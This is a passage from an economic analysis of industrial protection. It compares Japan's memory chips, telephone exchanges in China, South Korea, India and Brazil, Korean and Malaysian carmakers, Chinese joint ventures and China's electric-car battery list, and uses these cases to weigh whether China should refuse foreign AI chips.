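For a country in China's position, this strengthens the case for refusing foreign chips, provided that domestic factories can make the extra chips. If foreign companies no longer share their knowledge, γ falls towards zero and a domestic chipmaker has to learn more from its own production. In the example above, the cost saving from protection would then rise from 5% towards 20%.

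Experience with one generation of memory chips helped companies little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a worthwhile benefit in only two cases, from the 4K to the 16K chip and from the 256K to the 1-megabit chip. Japanese companies had sold their 4K chips only in their protected home market, so protection may well have helped them with the 16K. But experience with the 16K did not clearly help with the 64K, which Japan came to dominate. Joint research better explains that success, since NTT gave other Japanese companies its designs and production methods for 64K and 256K chips at little cost.

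### What else Japan had

Japanese companies had legal access to the best foreign technology, and many American chipmakers that couldn't invest in Japan sold licences there instead. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a semiconductor industry without substantial foreign technology. They think this explains why China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies much like those of America's Asian allies. China can't make the bargain with Nvidia that MITI made with Texas Instruments, because US export controls stop American companies from sharing their most advanced chip technology with China, however much they want to sell there.

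Protected Japanese companies also had strong domestic competitors. Ten of the 32 companies in Irwin and Klenow's data were Japanese, and many belonged to large electronics groups that could afford big factories. These groups also used chips, but Baldwin and Krugman note that each bought most of its chips from other companies and sold most of the chips it made to outside customers. A company with a poor product could therefore lose orders to another Japanese company, even if no American company could compete. Brazil also had many computer makers, but most were too small to manufacture efficiently.

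Foreign customers gave Japanese companies a larger market and a test of quality. By Baldwin and Krugman's figures, a typical Japanese producer of 16K memory chips exported almost a third of its output, and Flamm's higher estimate of market share suggests the true proportion was larger. Huawei has no comparable test yet, because it can't meet demand at home and has little to export.

### Winning the memory market and losing it

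Japan passes the first test of lasting capability, at least in memory chips, because its companies overtook the American leaders. In 1988 and 1989, the six largest producers of the 1-megabit DRAM were the five members of the VLSI project and Samsung of South Korea.

Japan also made progress towards producing chips without foreign inputs. The VLSI project developed an early *stepper*, a lithography machine that exposes a wafer one chip at a time, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Impressive Achievements in Microfabrication Equipment*. The camera maker Nikon became a leading supplier of these machines, while Brazil's computer industry had nothing similar. However, no foreign government ever cut off Japan's chipmakers, so it is unclear how well they would have managed alone.

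The industry easily survived the end of formal protection. In the 1980s, after the quotas had gone, its share of the world DRAM market passed 50%, according to Japan Corporate History & Strategy's *Semiconductors*. US chipmakers then accused Japanese companies of selling below cost to drive them out of business. In Flamm's model, prices can fall below cost for part of a memory chip's life without any such intention, because companies are still learning to make the chip and have already paid for their factories. Even so, under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its companies to cut production. Irwin and Klenow estimate that this had about the same effect as a 25% increase in Japanese costs for 64K and 256K chips. The higher prices probably also helped Samsung, which could charge them without being bound by the agreement.

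Japan lost its lead in memory chips over the following decades. Elpida, which had combined the memory businesses of several Japanese electronics groups, went bankrupt in 2012, and the American company Micron bought it. That was more than 30 years after Japan had removed its last legal barriers, so the end of protection probably did not cause the loss. An early lead in memory chips does not guarantee a later one, as Irwin and Klenow's results for successive generations suggest. Japanese companies remain strong in some other chips, and Sony supplies about half of the image sensors in smartphones. But the government has been offering large subsidies since 2021 to bring back advanced chipmaking, according to *Semiconductor industry in Japan*.

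## Telephone exchanges in China, South Korea, India and Brazil

In the 1980s China let foreign makers of telephone equipment sell to its very large market if they brought their technology with them, a bargain that resembled Japan's with Texas Instruments. Chinese companies that began by making exchanges for small towns, above all Huawei, went on to lead the world in network equipment, which makes this the most encouraging precedent for China's chipmakers. But China bought many foreign exchanges while its own companies learned to make them, and the state shifted its purchasing towards Chinese products only after they existed. South Korea, India and Brazil also developed their own exchanges, with very different results. Lee, Mani and Mu (2012) compare all four countries in *Explaining Divergent Stories of Catch-up in the Telecommunication Equipment Industry*.

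### Why digital exchanges were hard to build

A telephone exchange connects a caller's line to the line of the person being called. Older exchanges used moving switches to make a physical path between the two lines and hold it for the whole call. A digital exchange measures the caller's voice 8,000 times a second and records each measurement as an 8-bit number, producing 64,000 bits per second. It sends numbers from many callers down one wire, giving each caller a regular time slot. To connect a call, it stores the numbers as they arrive and sends them out in a different order, so that the caller's numbers leave in the other person's slot.

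Most of the difficulty lay in getting the parts to work together. An exchange has to handle thousands of calls at once, bill for them, find its own faults, work with every other exchange in the country and run almost without interruption. ETRI's *Leap Forward for Future Information Communications*, a history by South Korea's state electronics laboratory, compares one exchange's complexity with that of 200 to 300 small computers combined. According to Tan (2003), in *Telecommunications, Technology and China's Modernization*, foreign manufacturers each spent more than ten years and billions in research money on their exchanges.

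### How China learned while importing

China's first digital exchange, a Fujitsu F-150, arrived in Fujian province at the end of 1982, when Chinese factories could make only older, electromechanical exchanges. Operators then bought from so many suppliers that by 1995 they were reportedly using every major model in the world (Liu and Dalum, 2008, *Path-following or Leapfrogging in Catching-up*).

The government also pressed foreign companies to manufacture in China with local partners. The first joint venture, Shanghai Bell, was formed in 1984 by a Chinese state company and a Belgian manufacturer that later became part of Alcatel. Officials set targets for the share of its components that had to come from China, rising from about 20% to 70% by 1993, and reviewed its progress when it applied to renew its licences to import parts. China was therefore willing to restrict component imports, but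 it used the threat to get more production and technology from a foreign company it wanted to keep.

Foreign partners generally held back their most important technology, and Liu and Dalum doubt that the state-owned partners tried very hard to get it. Chinese engineers learned more from routine work. At Shanghai Bell, they did 80% of the work of adapting its exchange for Chinese customers, and the company's maintenance centres trained many more engineers. Mu and Lee (2005) found in *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up* that knowledge spread from Shanghai Bell to Huawei and to the group that developed the first successful Chinese exchange. They consider this a main reason for China's success, along with trading market access for technology and the government's promotion of the industry.

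That first successful exchange was the HJD-04. A state laboratory had produced a digital exchange in 1986 but failed to commercialize it. In 1989 Shanghai Bell's state-owned partner hired an army engineering institute to develop a commercial one. The chief engineer had worked with the Fujitsu F-150 for years, and the team combined ideas from that exchange, Shanghai Bell's exchange and recent computer design. They finished in November 1991, and the HJD-04 went on sale in 1992 at half the price per line of existing exchanges.

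The HJD-04 weakens the case that China should have refused foreign exchanges, because its designers learned from imported ones. If China had banned imports in 1982, its factories would have had the whole market but nothing modern to sell and few foreign machines to study.

Tan's figures, some of which are estimates, show where China's exchanges came from.

| Year | Imports | Joint ventures in China | Chinese companies |
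|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1987 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 1992 | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| 1997 | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| 2000 | 0% | 57% | 43% |

Joint ventures replaced most of the imports. From 1987 to 1997, imports' share of the Chinese market fell by 84 percentage points, while joint ventures gained 52 points and Chinese companies gained 32. Huawei and its Chinese rivals therefore never had the home market to themselves. Even in 2000, exchanges that Alcatel, Siemens and other foreign companies made in China still had more than half of the market.

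### Starting in the countryside

Foreign companies had designed their exchanges for big cities in rich countries, and in China they sold mainly to big cities. County towns and villages needed something smaller and much cheaper. The HJD-04 was made for this market, and Huawei and ZTE, both from the southern city of Shenzhen, soon entered it too.

Ren Zhengfei, a former army officer, founded Huawei with a few friends in 1988. The company began by importing telephone equipment through Hong Kong. China Economic Review's *Foreign switch* dates its breakthrough to 1992, when it designed its own chip, which made its products better and cheaper. In 1994 Huawei received a licence to connect its small digital exchange to the public network, and in 1995 it received one for a large exchange. ZTE launched a rural exchange in 1993 and won 13% of the rural market that year.

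Selling to rural areas gave these companies much of the benefit that protection is meant to provide under the infant-industry argument. They could sell a basic product, find its faults in use and spend the revenue on a better one, without any city having to give up a superior foreign exchange. Imports also created demand for their products, because China had bought so many incompatible foreign systems that operators needed equipment to link them. Huawei and ZTE were quick to supply it.

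AI chips have no obvious equivalent of the rural market. Nvidia makes both its best chips and weaker ones for China, so it has overlooked few customers, although there are many it can't legally serve.

### The state begins to favour Chinese exchanges

In 1996 the telecommunications ministry brought Chinese manufacturers together with more than 30 provincial and local telephone authorities and urged the authorities to buy Chinese exchanges. They signed orders for more than five million lines and eventually ordered over seven million. A second meeting in 1997 produced agreements for 17 million lines over two years. State banks lent buyers the money, and the government reduced sales taxes on domestic equipment.

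The government also used higher tariffs, quotas and import licences, but these probably mattered less. By 1997 imports made up only 5% of the market, and a tariff on finished exchanges did not protect Huawei from exchanges made at a factory in Shanghai. According to Lightwave's *China's telecom strategy hampered by trade restrictions*, China announced in the late 1990s that it would join an international agreement removing tariffs on information technology.

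Official purchasing was much more important. China's four main domestic manufacturers shipped about 21% of the country's new exchange lines in 1996, 34% in 1997 and 41% in 1998. Over 1997 and 1998 they shipped 15.5 million lines, slightly fewer than the 1997 meeting had arranged for operators to buy. Operators would surely have bought some of these lines without official pressure, since they were cheap and several models had been in service for years. But the government's help was probably a large part of the reason the four companies' market share almost doubled in two years.

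Liu and Dalum conclude that government support was important but probably not the dominant factor, and the order of events supports this. Chinese companies had gone from nothing to about a fifth of the market by 1996, the year of the first meeting. The state had already helped them by developing the HJD-04 and deciding which exchanges could join the ministry's network, but this gave buyers a Chinese option without taking away foreign ones. Later purchasing policy was closer to the refusal of Nvidia's chips, though still fairly mild. Guidelines that officials circulated in 1998 favoured domestic equipment when its price and quality were similar to those of imports, and provinces with plenty of revenue could largely choose for themselves.

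### South Korea, India and Brazil

South Korean families in the 1970s waited two or three years for a telephone. In February 1976 ministers decided to develop an electronic exchange at home instead of depending on expensive imports, a programme later known as TDX, for "time division exchange". ETRI's researchers started with very small prototypes. The second, in 1980, had 200 lines, and the third, which they tested at a post office in 1982, had 500. They then asked for 24 billion won over five years, when a large factory cost about five billion. A 9,600-line model began carrying calls in 1984, and commercial service followed in March 1986.

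The design suited a country with little experience because it spread control of the exchange among hundreds of cheap 8-bit microprocessors, so separate teams could develop and test their parts before joining them together. The HJD-04 also divided control, among up to 32 identical modules. ETRI says the wait for a telephone later fell to about a week, though it may be giving its own exchange too much of the credit.

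In India, a state laboratory called the Centre for Development of Telematics, or C-DOT, developed digital exchanges and passed the designs to manufacturers. *The dragon vs. the elephant*, a comparison of China and India, describes the laboratory as technically very competent. But the manufacturers did no research of their own, and nobody gave the laboratory strategic direction. India failed to keep up as technology changed, and local affiliates of multinational companies came to dominate its equipment industry.

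Brazil's exchange, Trópico, came from CPqD, the research centre of the state telephone company Telebrás. According to a 1998 Brazilian account published by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, Telebrás wanted an alternative to foreign exchanges and enough understanding of the technology to buy foreign ones wisely. Conexis' *CPqD Linha do tempo* (2020) dates a model for up to 4,000 subscribers to 1984 and a larger one to 1991.

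Trópico did better than most of the small computers Brazil protected in the same years. By the end of 1997 it had 17% of the country's 19.1 million fixed lines, compared with 29% for Ericsson, 23% for NEC and 19% for Siemens, according to Melo and Gutierrez in *Telecomunicações Pós-Privatização*. The foreign companies made most of their equipment in Brazil because Telebrás required high local content. But neither they nor the Brazilian companies ever exported much.

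### Why the results diverged

Telephone markets opened in the 1990s just as operators were moving their spending to mobile networks, so a company whose only good product was a fixed-line exchange had little time to profit from it. Brazil imported almost all the equipment for its first mobile networks duty-free. Its trade deficit in telecommunications equipment rose from $257 million in 1992 to $2.45 billion in 1997. In 1998 the government privatised Telebrás, and Melo and Gutierrez worried that the new owners, many of them foreign, would buy from their usual global suppliers.

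Chinese companies struggled with mobile technology too. By Tan's figures, they supplied only 3% of the country's mobile network equipment in 1999 and 10% in 2001. They stayed in the business largely because they did their own research and could pay for it. In 2002 Huawei spent about 19% of its revenue on research and ZTE about 10%. An Indian manufacturer that had relied on C-DOT's designs had no similar research team to develop mobile equipment.

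Early access to the technology was not enough on its own. The state company that owned part of Shanghai Bell and sponsored the HJD-04 was still China's largest equipment maker in 2002, but it spent less than 1% of its revenue on research. Great Dragon, which the government formed in 1995 from nine manufacturers of the HJD-04, led the domestic industry at first but later fell to fourth among the main Chinese manufacturers. Former employees blamed poor management and wasted resources. China didn't have to depend on Great Dragon because Huawei and ZTE competed with it.

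The lack of company research explains Brazil's result less well. About 200 engineers from a Brazilian company, Promon, and from Alcatel worked on Trópico beside a similar number from CPqD. Brazil's greater problem was probably the size of its market. An exchange costs a great deal to develop however many a company sells, so if development costs F, each additional line costs v to make and the company sells N lines,

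average cost per line = v + F/N

Suppose F is $300 million, an invented figure. Development then adds $100 to the cost of each line if it is spread over three million lines, roughly the number Trópico had in 1997, but only $10 if it is spread over 30 million. Chinese exporters earned about $233 a line in 1996, so a $90 difference would have mattered a lot. Suppliers delivered 24 million new lines in China in 1998, more than all the fixed lines in Brazil.

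South Korea had a smaller market than China's, so size can't be the whole explanation. Liu and Dalum point to South Korea's next choice of technology, the mobile standard of the American company Qualcomm. Samsung and LG became strong in equipment for that standard. Dell'Oro, a market research firm, now ranks Samsung among the five leading suppliers of mobile network equipment, with Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and ZTE, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Global telecom infrastructure market outlook after a dismal 2024*. It is hard to say how much Samsung owes to TDX, because it was also one of the world's largest makers of phones and memory chips.

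All four countries also started copying telephone exchanges when the technology's development was already fairly predictable. Mu and Lee considered this an important advantage. Tan found that Chinese companies were much slower to make advanced internet routers, partly because the software was complex and partly because China had no rival supplier it could use to press Cisco for technology. Nvidia's position in AI chips is more like Cisco's than like that of the many companies that competed to sell telephone exchanges to China.

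Lee (2005) argues in *Making a Technological Catch-up* that newcomers need foreign knowledge at every stage, and that they reach a crisis when the leaders stop selling or licensing technology to them and they have to design products themselves. Chinese exchange makers got through that stage while they could still study foreign equipment, hire engineers from joint ventures and buy foreign components. US export controls now make all three harder for Chinese makers of AI chips, and refusing Nvidia's products doesn't make any of them easier.

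### How lasting the success was

China's early exports were modest. In 1996 it sold 270,000 lines abroad for $63 million, and some of Shanghai Bell's first foreign customers, including North Korea and Cuba, couldn't or wouldn't buy on the international market. But by 2005 Huawei made about 60% of its sales outside China, and in 2006 it was the world's largest supplier of traditional exchanges. According to Business Standard, a 2022 Dell'Oro report put Huawei's share of global telecommunications equipment revenue at 28.7%, more than any other company's. Huawei and ZTE were still winning 5G contracts in 2025, according to Reuters' *Tariffs Give Huawei ZTE Big Win over US, West in Vietnam* (2025). China easily passes the first two tests of lasting capability, because its companies caught up with the leaders and sold widely abroad.

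The other programmes left less behind. Trópico survives as a company that separated from CPqD in 1999, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. TRAI (2018), India's telecommunications regulator, found that the country still imported most of its network equipment, and Palit (2012) found in *Dragon in the Elephant's Backyard* that Chinese imports had played a critical part in the spread of its mobile networks. India's laboratory, C-DOT, has since returned with software for fourth-generation networks, which now serves more than 15 million users of the state-owned operator, according to Voice&Data's *Cultural shift powers C-DOT's push in India's telecom innovation*. C-DOT thus kept its skills for decades after its exchanges had lost the market, but it still needed a state customer willing to try its work.

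Huawei's weakness was its dependence on foreign chips. It designed many of its own but paid foreign companies such as Texas Instruments to make them. Tan, writing in 2003, considered this sensible because technology then moved fairly freely between China and most other countries. The United States ended this arrangement by restricting sales to Huawei in 2019 and, in 2020, barring foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for the company. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* that Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. Huawei had sold 240 million phones in 2019 and hoped to sell only 30 million in 2023. It saved its stockpiled chips for network equipment and its most expensive phones, which helps explain why it still led the network market after losing most of its phone business.

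In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor that Huawei had designed and SMIC had made in China. SMIC gave Huawei a domestic replacement for TSMC, but CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* put SMIC four to five years behind TSMC. It also warned that as few as 15% of the chips on each wafer might work, because SMIC had to expose the same layer several times with older lithography machines. SMIC couldn't produce the chip without these imported machines, and the phone's memory came from South Korea. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment that an advanced chip factory needs.

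## Cars in South Korea and Malaysia

South Korea and Malaysia both shut out foreign cars to build national carmakers, Hyundai and Proton. Hyundai became one of the largest car companies in the world. Proton exported very little, and in 2017 its owner sold almost half of it to a Chinese company. The two carmakers had access to similar technology and, for a time, the same partner, Mitsubishi. The usual explanation for the difference is that South Korea made its companies sell abroad, where import barriers didn't protect them.

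### Hyundai and the Pony

South Korea banned imports of finished cars in 1962 and kept the ban until the late 1980s. Companies could import parts free of duty, so they began by assembling foreign models from kits. Köllner's *Südkoreas Automobilindustrie vor der Jahrtausendwende* puts their combined output in 1962 at 1,710 cars. Hyundai started in 1967 by assembling the Ford Cortina.

In 1974 a government plan pushed carmakers to manufacture in Korea instead of assembling kits. Hyundai was already planning a model of its own, the Pony, which went into production in 1975. *Asia's Next Giant* (Amsden 1989) counts 18 transfers of foreign technology that went into the Pony. Hyundai got engine-block designs, transmissions and rear axles from Japan, help with its factory and engines from England, and the car's design from Italy. It sometimes bought the same technology from two suppliers, so it didn't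 depend entirely on either.

Exports began in July 1976, when Hyundai sold five Ponys to Ecuador, according to Financial News (2026). The Pony later became Canada's best-selling model for a while, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Pony* (2011). The United States was harder to enter because in 1982 the car failed 12 of its 35 safety requirements, including those on head-on and side collisions. Hyundai had set up an engineering centre and was licensing more than 30 further technologies. It also sold 10% of its shares to Mitsubishi in return for help with engines and transmissions, but kept full management control and the right to compete in Mitsubishi's markets.

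When Amsden visited Hyundai in 1985, managers said that Mitsubishi's assembly line in Japan ran about one and a half times as fast as theirs and needed fewer workers for each job. Hyundai's own machine-tool department had built a quarter of the equipment in its new factory, but half came from Japan. According to Amsden and Kang's *Learning to Be Lean in an Emerging Economy* (1995), Hyundai could develop a new model without outside help by 1991, though it did so by combining the best foreign designs and had not yet invented a major component of its own.

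### Proton and its small home market

In 1980, Malaysia's 11 vehicle assembly plants produced 122 models for foreign brands. Mahathir Mohamad, who became prime minister in 1981, wanted a national car. According to Athukorala's *Industrialisation through State-MNC Partnership* (2014), the government also wanted more ethnic Malays in an industry that foreign companies and Malaysians of Chinese descent dominated. In May 1983 a state holding company agreed to form Proton with Mitsubishi, which took a 30% share. The first Proton, a version of the Mitsubishi Lancer, left the factory in 1985.

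The Malaysian government put tariffs of 80% to 150% on finished cars. It also put a 40% duty on imported kits but exempted Proton. It pressed other assemblers not to make models that would compete with Proton's. These advantages made a Proton at least 10% cheaper than an equivalent car at first, and about 20% cheaper by the late 1990s. Proton had 64% of the market in 1990, and The Malaysian Insight reports that its share peaked at 74% in 1993.

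Even a carmaker with a large share of the Malaysian market would sell too few cars there to make them cheaply. A plant had to make about 200,000 cars a year to be efficient, but Malaysians bought only 80,000 in 1990 and 225,000 in 1995. The government also divided this market by creating a second national carmaker, Perodua, with the Japanese company Daihatsu. In 2000 the two national carmakers together sold about 262,000 cars at home, enough for only one efficient plant.

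Proton therefore needed exports, but the government hadn't planned for them. The contract with Mitsubishi was for a car to sell in Malaysia. When a recession hit the home market in 1985, Mahathir suddenly ordered Proton to start exporting within two years. Mitsubishi had little reason to help, since Protons would compete with its own small cars. Proton found other dealers, and by the late 1990s it was selling over 10,000 cars a year in Britain, at much lower prices than in Malaysia. In 2009 it sold only 960 there. A plan to sell 100,000 a year in the United States collapsed when the cars failed to get technical approval.

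Malaysia lowered car tariffs for its neighbours in January 2008, later than it had promised. Proton's market share had already fallen from 63% in 2000 to 30% in 2007. ISEAS (2017), from a research institute in Singapore, reports that observers blamed both Perodua and the loss of tariff protection. Athukorala's figures suggest that foreign brands caused more of Proton's lasting loss. Perodua gained about 14 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, but by 2012 its share was back to 30%, almost the same as in 2000. By then, foreign brands had gained nearly all of the 41 points that Proton had lost.

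In 2006, talks with Volkswagen failed, reportedly because Proton wouldn't accept a large foreign shareholder. The government sold the company to the Malaysian group DRB-HICOM in 2012. The Edge Markets reports that Proton had lost 1.93 billion ringgit under its new owner by March 2015. In 2017, the Chinese carmaker Geely bought 49.9% of Proton for 460 million ringgit ($107 million), according to Sukumaran. Proton's sales have since recovered, helped by the X70, a version of a Geely model described in Caixin Global's *With Proton Partnership, Geely Treads Carefully Into Southeast Asia* (2019).

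### The two industries compared

| | South Korea | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Ban on finished cars from 1962 | Tariffs of 80–150% in the 1980s and 140–300% in 2005 |
| Volume | 1,710 cars made in 1962, 2.2 million in 1996 | About 52,000 Protons sold at home in 1990, 179,000 in 2000 |
| Home share | Almost 100% under the ban | Proton: 64% in 1990, 63% in 2000, 12–14% in 2016 |
| Exports | 38% of cars made in 1993 | Under 10% of Proton's sales in the early 2000s |
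| Opening | Late 1980s, but 1999 for Japanese cars | 2008 for cars from Southeast Asia |

South Korea kept out Japanese cars, probably the most dangerous competition for Hyundai, until 32 years after Hyundai started making cars. Proton had been making cars for about 23 years when Malaysia cut its tariffs in 2008, so a shorter period of protection does not explain South Korea's success. Malaysia's trade minister, however, argued in Malaysiakini that Japan and South Korea had protected their carmakers only in the short and medium term, and that Proton should "graduate" too.

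South Korea clearly passes two of the three tests of lasting capability, since its carmakers closed much of the gap with the leaders and kept growing after the market opened. Korean companies have exported more than 76 million vehicles since 1976. The third test is whether these companies could produce without foreign inputs. Nobody has tested this, and in 1992 Korean carmakers and parts makers had 458 technology agreements with Japanese companies alone. Malaysia's Proton fails the test of surviving without protection, at least as an independent company.

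### How export discipline works

Amsden attributes South Korea's success to the state demanding results in return for its help. Companies that met its targets received cheap loans and licences to expand, and the government owned the commercial banks, so it could easily withhold credit from those that didn't. She considers export targets the sternest of these demands, and they applied to nearly all large companies, however good their political connections. A carmaker can sell a bad car at home if buyers have no alternative, but exporting it is harder because customers in a country like Canada can buy a Toyota instead.

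A simple calculation shows how much an export target limits inefficiency. Suppose a carmaker gets the world price *w* for each car it exports, and a fraction *t* more for each car it sells at home. If it exports a share *x* of its cars, it breaks even at a unit cost of

c = w × (1 + (1 − x) × t)

If home buyers pay 80% above the world price, a company that exports nothing can survive with costs 80% above that price. If it has to export 38% of its cars at the world price, its costs can be at most 50% above. The export target makes the company more efficient, but home buyers still pay for much waste. Exports are weaker evidence of competitiveness while the home market is closed, because a company can use its profits there to sell cheaply abroad.

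Price controls limited those profits in South Korea. Amsden and Kang report that carmakers could charge more than the world price for a new model, but the government discouraged them from raising the price later. After inflation, the average price of a Korean car fell over time, so even a carmaker with no foreign customers had to cut its costs to keep making money.

Hyundai also learned things from selling abroad that it would have learned slowly, if at all, in a closed market. The American safety rules revealed specific weaknesses in the Pony, and Hyundai aimed its next small car at foreign buyers from the start. Proton's exports exposed faults too, but its managers couldn't fix them without Mitsubishi, which supplied the design and ran the company from 1988.

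China can't easily use export discipline for AI chips during the current shortage, because exports would take chips away from its own AI companies.

### Other explanations

Market size explains only part of the difference. South Korea had 130,000 cars on its roads in 1970, while Malaysian plants were assembling 48,000 a year by 1974, so Hyundai didn't start with an obviously larger market. But sales of Korean-made cars at home then grew by about 27% a year from 1975 to 1990, or roughly 35-fold. By 1996 Korean companies were selling about 1.6 million vehicles a year at home, seven times the number of cars Malaysians bought in 1995. Hyundai could therefore build large factories with less risk than Proton.

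Thailand built a large car industry without a national champion or a huge home market. Its policies were much like Malaysia's until the mid-1980s, when it began encouraging foreign carmakers to export from their Thai factories. The two countries made similar numbers of vehicles in the early 1990s, but by 2012 Thailand made three times as many as Malaysia. Foreign companies still owned the brands, however.

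Having several carmakers made the South Korean government's threats believable. Shinjin, which had been larger than Hyundai in the 1960s, ran into financial trouble in the 1970s, and the government eventually passed its holdings to another business group, Daewoo. The government also abandoned Asia Motors, which became part of Kia. The owners lost their companies, but the factories kept working. Malaysia relied on one company, Proton, for its national car. Proton's suppliers included many supporters of the ruling party, and the government repeatedly put more money into the company.

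Shinjin is an imperfect example of the state punishing bad management, because bad luck probably contributed as much to its failure. Amsden attributes its collapse to the oil crisis of the 1970s and competition from the Pony, but the Pony had been in production for only about a year when Shinjin sold its half of a joint venture with General Motors to a state bank in 1976. Shinjin had also lost its earlier partner, Toyota, in 1972, because Toyota wanted to do business in China, which then barred companies that operated in South Korea.

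Engineering skill and control over technology matter at least as much as exports. Daewoo had the same closed market as Hyundai and began making cars at about the same time, but General Motors controlled product development at its joint venture with Daewoo. As late as 1995, Daewoo couldn't design its own engines. Export pressure was therefore not enough to make every Korean carmaker as successful as Hyundai. Proton depended on Mitsubishi much as Daewoo depended on General Motors, and it did not buy a foreign engineering company, Lotus, until 1996.

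Hyundai also had more industrial experience than Proton. It had assembled cars for eight years before making the Pony, and it belonged to a large group that could provide money, machinery and parts. Malaysia had experienced assemblers too, but the government created Proton partly to displace them.

All of this makes it hard to say how much export discipline contributed on its own. Amsden's evidence comes mainly from detailed studies of about 35 Korean enterprises, which show how they learned but not how they would have done without export targets. The comparison with Malaysia supports the narrower conclusion that export targets help when a company controls its own designs and can lose the government's support. Mahathir also demanded exports, but Proton wasn't free to pursue them and had little reason to fear failure.

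### Joint ventures in China

China let foreign carmakers in, but only as partners of Chinese companies. It kept out most imported cars, with tariffs of 180% or 220% before 1994. Early joint ventures mainly assembled imported kits of outdated models, and Chinese companies learned little from them. A 1994 national policy therefore banned kit assembly, required joint ventures to set up research centres, encouraged the use of local parts and limited foreign ownership to 50%. China lifted that limit in 2022.

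In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) measured how much the Chinese partners learned. They used car owner surveys from J.D. Power, a market research company, that covered nearly all models made in China from 2001 to 2014. Owners reported faults in nine areas, such as the engine and the seats, and rated their satisfaction in ten.

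Bai and colleagues tested whether Chinese car companies had learned from their foreign partners by checking whether each company's own cars had the same strengths as its partner's. For example, BMW's joint venture with the Chinese company Brilliance made cars with especially good engines. If Brilliance had learned from BMW, its own cars should also have had good engines compared with the rest of the car. Simply comparing companies with and without foreign partners would have been misleading, because all the companies with partners were state-owned and might have improved at a different rate anyway.

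From each model's score in each area, they subtracted the model's overall quality that year and the usual score in that area for cars of its type. This left the model's relative strength in each area. They then compared every Chinese model with every joint-venture model. When a joint-venture model was one unit better in some area, its Chinese partner's models of the same type were 0.098 units better in that area than other Chinese companies' models.

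To turn this into an effect on overall quality, Bai and colleagues assumed that partners passed on general quality at the same rate as particular strengths. The partners' own models had 498 faults per 100 cars in 2001, compared with an average of 179 for joint-venture models over the whole period. The estimated gain was therefore

0.098 × (498 − 179) ≈ 31 fewer faults per 100 cars

The partners' models had 375 fewer faults per 100 cars in 2014 than in 2001, so this accounts for 8.3% of the improvement. In an earlier draft, Bai and colleagues used a somewhat different method and estimated that learning from foreign partners raised the Chinese partners' sales by only 0.9% to 3.9% between 2007 and 2014.

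There is fairly good evidence that the Chinese companies really learned from their partners. The similarity appeared mainly in partnerships more than ten years old, and customers rarely considered a joint-venture car and its partner's own model as alternatives. Movement of workers accounted for about a third of the effect and shared suppliers for about a seventh, though these estimates don't prove cause and effect. Formal technology sales played almost no part, since only 27 of the industry's 10,626 patent transfers and licences came from a joint venture.

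Foreign companies also needed a reason to share what they knew. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025), a theoretical study, argues that a foreign partner shares more technology when it values future business with its host more highly. Local demand could strengthen that incentive. For example, most of Beijing's roughly 80,000 taxis between 2004 and 2015 came from Hyundai's joint venture there.

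The 8.3% measures only the extra benefit of having a foreign partner, not the whole benefit of letting foreign carmakers in. Chinese companies without partners could still hire joint ventures' engineers, buy from their suppliers and learn by competing with them, and the study's method removes any gain that all Chinese companies shared. Faults in these companies' cars fell 62%, from 348 per 100 cars in 2001–2003 to 133 in 2014. The companies included BYD, now a leading maker of electric cars, and Geely, which later bought its stake in Proton.

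Chinese carmakers greatly improved their cars while competing with Volkswagen, Toyota and General Motors models made in China, so they did not need a home market to themselves to learn. The study can't show how they would have done if China had excluded foreign companies altogether.

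## China's exclusion of foreign electric-car batteries, 2015 to 2019

China let Volkswagen and Toyota build cars in the country, but for about four years it kept foreign companies from supplying most of the batteries for its electric cars. Two Chinese companies, CATL and BYD, now make more than half of the world's electric-car batteries. *Why China Succeeds* (2026) presents the policy as strong and successful protection of an infant industry. The policy is the recent case that most encourages supporters of refusing foreign AI chips. Economists have also simulated what would have happened without it, which gives a direct estimate of how much the refusal added.

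### An approved list tied to subsidies

In March 2015 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published standards for makers of car batteries, covering production capacity, safety and research. That November it began listing the companies that met them. Applying was supposedly voluntary, according to Quartz, but cars with unlisted batteries had little chance of a purchase subsidy. By 2016 the lists named 57 companies, none of them foreign.

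China did not ban foreign batteries, but it excluded them by denying subsidies to cars that used them. Argus' *China keeps EV sector shut for Korean battery producers* put the subsidy at up to 40% of a car's price, so a car with a Korean battery would cost buyers far more than a subsidised rival. The exclusion was never total. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, found that the share of electric models sold in China with Chinese batteries rose from just below 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019.

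South Korea's LG Chem and Samsung SDI each finished a battery factory in China in October 2015, one month before the first list appeared, according to Yang and Sun in *Recharge* (2018). Greentech Media's *South Korean Battery Makers Face a Surprise Challenge in China* says the two plants could supply 50,000 and 40,000 cars a year. Both companies failed the fourth round of screening in June 2016, and Caixin's *Electric-Vehicle Makers Hit By Battery Troubles* (2016) reported that carmakers were unsure which batteries to design their next models around. The ministry was still tightening the link between the list and subsidies that September, according to The Korea Times' *Batteries take spark out of Hyundai electric cars' China advance* (2016). In 2017 Samsung suspended the expansion of its plant and LG sold its factory to the Chinese carmaker Geely. News18a also names Panasonic, the Japanese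 company that supplied Tesla, among the large foreign makers missing from the list.

It isn't certain that officials set out to protect Chinese companies. BEST Magazine reported that the Korean companies had fallen short of a capacity requirement. The Elec blamed a diplomatic dispute over THAAD, an American missile-defence system that South Korea agreed to host in July 2016. The dispute may have prolonged the exclusion but can't have started it, because the first list was already eight months old and had left out a Japanese company too. A technical shortfall was no longer a very convincing explanation by 2019, when the ministry gave preliminary approval to five models with LG or Samsung batteries and then refused them subsidies.

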